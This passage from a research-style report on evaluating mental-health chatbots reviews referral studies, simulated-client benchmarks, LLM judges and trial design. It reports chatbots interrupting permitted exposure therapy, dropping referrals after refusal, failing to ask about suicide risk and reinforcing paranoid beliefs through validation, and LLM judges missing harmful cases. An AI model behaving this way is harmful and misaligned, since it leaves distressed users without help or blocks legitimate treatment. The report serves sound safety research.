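Clinicians can turn some of these decisions into rules that a program can check. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians helped write a rule that requires a referral to a professional when severity is moderate or higher. Another rule forbids affirming self-harm but always allows the chatbot to validate the person's feelings. Such rules are easy to test and can prevent referrals in mild cases. During exposure, though, the referral rule could make the chatbot interrupt the most intense part of the memory. If the patient is in no immediate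 danger, the rule should let the chatbot wait until the exercise is over.

Offering a referral is also only a start, because many people will decline it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined up to ten referrals and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals.

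Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna both kept repeating the referral, but once the subject had changed, Gemini asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but seldom mentioned outside help. The models urged users to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of these. The reason matters because someone who fears that a helpline will send the police needs a different answer from someone who can't afford a therapist.

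The chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the danger was greater, recommending help through 1.26 more refusals when the user stated an intention to act than when the user passively wished to be dead. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. Nepal and colleagues do not know why, and they caution that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user never explained a refusal, though a real person might.

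### Research on treatment settings and graded responses

Researchers should first test whether models can use information about the treatment setting. They could write 200 exposure scenes and present each one three ways, with no stated setting, with the user's claim to be doing therapy homework, and with instructions from a clinic. Such instructions can be very specific. For example, the prompt for *VChatter* (2025), a system for social anxiety, tells the model to act as a psychotherapist and requires the patient to complete two tasks at one level of difficulty before moving to the next.

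Each scene should have a matching version with a real danger, such as the client saying during the exercise that she intends to kill herself that night. A good model would continue the exposure in the original scene and stop it in the dangerous one. Therapists trained in prolonged exposure should score the replies without knowing which model produced them. With 200 scenes at the highest severity, a success rate of 33% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points.

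To test whether safety training causes the interruptions, a team could train two copies of one open model. One would receive ordinary safety training, and the other would receive the same training plus examples of exposure therapy in which the right reply is to continue. If the original model and the second copy continued the exposure but the first copy interrupted it, that would be much stronger evidence for Suhas and colleagues' explanation. Neither experiment needs patients, so both could be finished within a year.

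A clinic would also need a way to authorize exposure therapy in a session. A therapist could open the session from the clinic's account, enter the treatment plan and set the distress level at which the chatbot must stop. The authorization would expire when the session ended, and users could not turn it on through their messages. Researchers should test this by having people try to persuade the chatbot to start exposure therapy without authorization.

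Graded responses need trials with real users. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found that a safety layer brought a chatbot's escalation closer to what clinicians preferred. But 499 of its 662 test conversations were unsafe, a far higher share than would occur in a public service, so the next test should include many more ordinary conversations. Giving a chatbot more context about risk does not necessarily make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI reported that its safety notes made no meaningful difference to which replies users preferred in everyday chats.

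A trial could compare two replies to users who disclose suicidal thoughts and decline a referral, with each user randomly assigned to one. Both replies would ask about immediate safety and repeat the offer of help, but one would also ask what makes that help hard to accept. If 10% of people contacted a service after the reply without this question and 15% after the reply with it, about 690 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also record who leaves the conversation and, with consent, ask users a week later whether they reached anyone. The trial should exclude people in immediate danger, who should get a human response straight away.

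## How to test whether a therapy chatbot is safe

Developers need several tests to know whether they are reducing bias, hallucination and misalignment, because no single test measures all three. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his family would be better off without him. A tester can see from one reply whether the chatbot asks if he is thinking of suicide. She can check for bias by comparing that reply with the reply to the same message from someone in a different demographic group. She also needs a current directory to check any helpline number, perhaps fifty turns of conversation to see whether the chatbot gradually comes to agree with him, and months to learn whether he recovered.

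Most published evidence comes from the quickest of these tests. Diel and colleagues found 29 articles on the risks of using chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen were vignette or benchmark studies, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots.

### What vignettes can show

Vignette studies are useful for comparing many products on the same task. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which researchers sent suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, and found that the mental health chatbots fell short. A RAND Corporation study, reported in DT Next's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*, used questions with different levels of risk. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the most dangerous ones, such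 as requests for specific instructions, but a test limited to those questions would have missed the chatbots' inconsistency on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm.

Vignette tests are also quick enough to run on new models as they come out. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* tested GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao on 20 invented patients. The researchers sent one message per conversation and examined only the first complete reply. They recorded the model names shown to users because the apps did not show the exact versions. If a company changes the model without changing its name, nobody can repeat the test on the same system.

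Starting a new conversation for each message makes the comparison fair but unrealistic, because real users often have long chat histories and personal settings that affect the replies. Diel and colleagues also point out that a bad reply may not harm anyone, because a user may recognise it as bad and ignore it. A vignette study can therefore show that a chatbot is capable of giving a dangerous reply, but not how many users receive one or what happens to them afterwards.

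Some assessments inspect an app's safety features as well as its replies. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* proposes a way to assess how well an app supports someone in crisis, since the app may be the first place that person turns. These features can fail. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that Alongside, an app whose dashboard school counsellors can review, labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". A counsellor who relied on that label might have missed a student in crisis.

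### Simulated clients and realistic distress

Testers can use simulated clients to see what a chatbot does after its first reply. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses them to examine how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One language model plays the user, another judges the conversation against a rubric written with clinicians, and the program combines the judgements into a rating of the chatbot (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, *VERA-MH*, 2026).

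The judge uses the rubric to check whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI. The judge rates each of these five dimensions as best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. One serious fault, such as a missing crisis number, is enough for the worst rating, even if the chatbot's words are kind.

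In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version of the test against clinicians' ratings. They wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person talked about it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 played these users in 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The conversations stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words.

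In half of the 90 conversations, the LLM judge found potential for serious harm because the chatbot failed to ask clearly about suicidal thoughts or current safety. Some users showed no sign of risk, so the failure was even more common in conversations with users who did. The chatbots rarely gave dangerous information directly, and the judge found only two conversations in which they described possible suicide methods. A test that looked only for forbidden content would therefore have missed the most common problem.

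The simulated users were only partly convincing. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication 2.89 out of 5 on average and noted that they tended to repeat themselves. Clinicians perceived the intended level of suicide risk in 71.6% of ratings, and a lower level in most of the rest. The users' openness about suicide matched what was intended in only 36.5% of ratings. People who hide their suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so if a simulated user who is supposed to be guarded reveals too much, the test is easier than its designers intended.

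*Psychiatric risk and pressure from the user*

A larger study in Nature Medicine, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of problems. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and Claude models scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

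Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. None of the nine chatbots came out in 2026.

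The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues think chatbots' ordinary supportive habits can worsen a user's illness, for example when repeated validation strengthens a paranoid belief. But the simulated users had instructions to provoke a safety failure, so they may also have pushed harder with each turn. Repeating the conversations with simulated users who had the same vulnerabilities but no such instructions would show how much of the increase comes from the chatbot.

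Another experiment provides better evidence that early replies affect later ones. The researchers took the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and some of the benefit lasted for at least five turns, but the difference in later replies averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

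Weilnhammer and colleagues regard their results as a minimum estimate of risk, because 30 profiles cannot represent every type of user. But the measured risk could also be higher than in normal use, because ordinary users do not usually try to make a chatbot fail and the researchers reached the models through developer interfaces, which lack some of the safeguards in consumer apps. The study is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they occur.

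Even a ten-turn test covers only a short encounter. ThePrint describes a test in India that used two invented users and more than 500 prompts over seven days. Safety performance got worse as the users' distress increased. Two users are too few to show who faces the most risk, but testing over several days could reveal problems that appear only after repeated visits to a chatbot.

### What EmoAgent's 34.4% means

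Some researchers try to measure harm by giving a simulated client a psychological questionnaire before and after it talks to a chatbot. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) tested four popular Character.AI characters, including a possessive demon and a manipulative chief executive. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. Each character talked to three patients per condition, and talked to each patient eight times in each of two conversational styles, Meow and Roar, for a total of 576 conversations.

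The paper's abstract says that mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4% of simulations. That figure is the lowest of six averages:

| Simulated condition | Worse after Meow | Worse after Roar |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusions | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Across all 576 conversations, the rate works out at about 59%. But Qiu and colleagues counted even a one-point increase in the questionnaire score as deterioration. Depression scores rose by at least five points, which clinicians consider meaningful, in 0 to 29.2% of conversations, depending on the character and style.

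Even the larger changes probably do not represent harm. The depression questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, so ten turns with a rude character should barely affect an honest answer. GPT-4o also had the conversation in its context when it completed the second questionnaire, and may have answered as if a patient who had just talked to a demon character should feel worse. The study did not measure how much the scores would have changed anyway, either by using a neutral character or by repeating the questionnaires with no conversation in between. These controls are particularly important because the rates for delusions were above 90%.

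Qiu and colleagues also tested EmoGuard, a set of programs that reads the conversation every three turns and advises the character how to respond. With EmoGuard, none of the simulated patients had a meaningful increase in depression in the two settings tested. This is promising, but the paper gives two different rates for the chief executive in the Roar style without EmoGuard, 29.2% and 9.4%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The experiment also doesn't show whether EmoGuard would help a real person.

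### Whether an LLM judge can replace a clinician

Large simulations depend on LLM judges, so Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of their 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot wrote the replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
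| GPT-4o judge with the clinicians' majority rating | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o judge as an additional rater alongside the clinicians | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o judge with itself over five runs | 0.98 |

A majority of three clinicians is steadier than any one of them because individual errors partly cancel out, so the 0.81 does not show that the judge was better than a clinician. The comparison between 0.76 and 0.77 is fairer, and it suggests that adding the judge to the panel barely changed agreement. The 0.98 shows only that the judge was consistent, which it could be while repeating the same mistakes.

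Overall agreement was good, but some disagreements were serious. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four LLM judges tested flagged 77% to 85% of the cases that most clinicians rated potentially harmful, so they missed roughly one in five. A developer who used one of these judges to approve a new model could release it with faults that most clinicians would have caught.

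The rubric probably helped because it broke the decision into 30 specific items. Weilnhammer and colleagues instead asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning individual replies were. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same replies was 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a clinician's ratings and the LLM judge's. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.) The researchers conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, which is true by this measure, but clinicians who agree so little are a weak standard for testing any judge.

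In the same study, the two LLM judges' ratings of whole conversations had a correlation of 0.91. Some of that agreement may come from similar training. Judges can still differ sharply when a treatment looks unlike ordinary support, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did on exposure therapy.

A judge that works for suicide risk may be useless for another problem. VERA-MH does not compare replies to people from different groups, so it cannot detect unequal treatment, and it does not systematically check drug facts. Developers should validate a judge separately for each task, with clinicians who know the treatment, and repeat the validation when chatbots change. Bentley and colleagues found that their GPT-4o judge agreed with clinicians less on Gemini 3's conversations (0.71) than on GPT-4o's (0.92). They had also noticed in practice that longer, more complex replies were harder to rate consistently.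 All six of their clinicians worked for Spring Health, so an outside team should repeat the study.

### Why a successful trial can miss rare harm

A randomised trial can show whether people get better because of a chatbot. Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The 106 people in the Therabot group used it for four weeks, and their symptoms improved more than the waiting-list group's.

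Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, it is hard to tell what caused the improvement. People in the Therabot group knew they were getting help, and some might have improved with any program that gave them daily attention. A comparison with a simple self-help app would have tested whether Therabot's conversations added anything.

Human supervision also limits what we can learn from the trial about safety. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot's inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Staff were right to intervene, but as a result nobody knows what would have happened if they hadn't.

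Even without supervision, a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm. If each of n people has the same chance p of being harmed, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is approximately 3/n

If none of the 106 people in the Therabot group had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or 28,000 people in a service with a million users. Counting all 210 participants would lower that upper limit to about 1.4%, but those on the waiting list did not use the chatbot. To show that a harm affects fewer than one user in 10,000, researchers would need to see no cases among about 30,000 users.

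A trial's average result can hide a small number of users who got much worse. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users improve by 5 points on a depression scale and the other 10 get worse by 10 points. The average improvement is 4.85 points, almost the same as if everyone had improved by 5. A trial report should also give the number of people who got much worse and describe what happened to them, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

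In a 2025 review in World Psychiatry, Hua and colleagues found that only 16% of studies of LLM chatbots tested clinical efficacy. Most of the others were at an earlier stage. People sometimes misquote the figure as the share of chatbots that have been tested for efficacy. The review does not measure that share, because one laboratory prototype can appear in several studies and a product with millions of users may appear in none.

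Readers can also misinterpret a trial if they ignore which part was randomized. Diel and colleagues describe a trial of 981 people in which those who chose to use a chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes and depended on it more. The randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. The worse outcomes may reflect lonely or distressed people choosing to use the chatbot more. A study of 3,843 adolescents in the same review gives some support to this explanation, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

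### What nobody has measured in real use

Diel and colleagues concluded from their review that nobody knows how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur when people seek mental health support, or how much harm they do. One survey in the review suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. The tests described above show that chatbots can fail, but multiplying a test's failure rate by the number of users would not give a sound estimate of harm, because test users are often at higher risk than ordinary ones and not every bad reply changes what someone does.

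The review excluded articles about benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which articles to include (a kappa of 0.44). They also say they found no randomised trials, although they describe the one with 981 people. These limits do not weaken their main point, because a few more vignette studies would not show what happens to users.

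Companies could monitor real conversations to measure how often failures occur, but they also need to check conversations that their detectors don't flag. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a seriously unsafe reply, and an LLM judge flags 80 of them along with 1% of the safe conversations. Clinicians who read all 1,079 flagged conversations will find the 80 unsafe ones but learn nothing about the 20 that the judge missed.

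They could also read a random 1,000 of the remaining conversations. They would probably find no unsafe replies, since only about one conversation in 5,000 contains one. But by the same rule as for the trial, finding none would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or nearly 300 missed failures. Clinicians can get a better estimate by reading more of the conversations that the judge almost flagged, as long as they also include some that it rated completely safe. The company should then publish the estimate with its margin of error, and say how many conversations people read.

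### Studies that would connect failures to harm

To find out whether a safety feature helps, researchers should change only that feature. Replacing the first concerning reply, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did, is a good candidate for such a test. A company could use a program to rewrite such replies before users see them, and turn the program on for a random half of consenting users. Both groups would keep the same emergency support. If the model, the prompt and the crisis messages all changed at once, researchers could not tell which change led to a good result.

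The size of such a trial depends on what it measures. If 2% of users without the feature receive a seriously unsafe reply during the trial and the feature halves this, about 2,300 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a serious harm that affects 0.2% of users, the same chance of detecting a reduction to 0.1% would take about 23,500 people per group. Researchers could use unsafe replies as the main outcome in each trial, record serious harms the same way each time, and combine results from several trials. They also need to check that the feature doesn't make people hide their distress or leave.

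Shared conversation logs could provide the missing estimates of how often failures occur. Researchers can learn what went wrong from the logs of people who report harm, but a company could also invite a random sample of its users to donate three months of conversations. Participants would complete a symptom questionnaire at the start and end, and could say which replies they had acted on. If 10,000 people took part and one in 1,000 suffered a serious harm, researchers would have about ten cases to compare with thousands of users who came to no harm.

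Clinicians would check a sample of these logs for false claims, missing warnings and agreement with harmful beliefs. To test for bias, they would need participants to state their own race, language and other relevant details, because guessing these from the conversation could introduce the stereotypes they want to measure. People who refuse to share such private material may differ from those who agree, so researchers should compare the two groups' age, amount of use and number of crisis flags, using totals that do not identify anyone.

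The logs also need to include technical details that users never see, including the exact model version, the system prompt and whether memory was on. With these details, an independent team could replay part of a conversation on a newer model, check whether the fault had gone, and tell whether a safer reply came from a better model or a different prompt.

An incident registry would catch harms too rare to appear in a sample. Users, families, clinicians and companies would report serious events to an independent body, much as doctors report suspected side effects of drugs. Each report should include when the symptoms and the heavy chatbot use began, any other changes in the person's life, and whether the symptoms eased after the use stopped. These details would help investigators judge whether a chatbot contributed, though one case can rarely settle the question.

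Investigators cannot tell from a registry how common an event is unless companies also report how many people use each model. Thirty reports about a chatbot with 300,000 users would be more worrying than thirty about one with 30 million. Reports also tend to increase after a news story, and people who live alone may never file one. Investigators should treat a cluster of similar reports as a reason to search the shared logs, and publish their findings even if the chatbot was not responsible.

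### What regulators ask for

Regulators have started to ask for evidence, but they still have no common standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including what evidence developers should provide before release and how they should monitor products afterwards. According to Diel and colleagues, the committee and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency have said that LLM-based mental health applications should be safe. Several US states have restricted the use of AI for mental health.

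Many of the chatbots people use for support make no medical claims, so they may never go through a medical device review. Human therapists can face malpractice claims, but Iftikhar says in Brown University's *New study* (2025) that no established regulatory framework covers LLM counsellors.

*AI Chatbots Are Becoming The First Step For Health Advice* (Rashid, 2026) describes COMPASS_GH, an initiative announced in February 2026 to define standards for safe, accurate and fair use of AI for general health questions. A regulator could also require a test such as VERA-MH, but Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH, their own test, as a comprehensive certification. A chatbot could pass it and still give the wrong drug dose or support a delusion.
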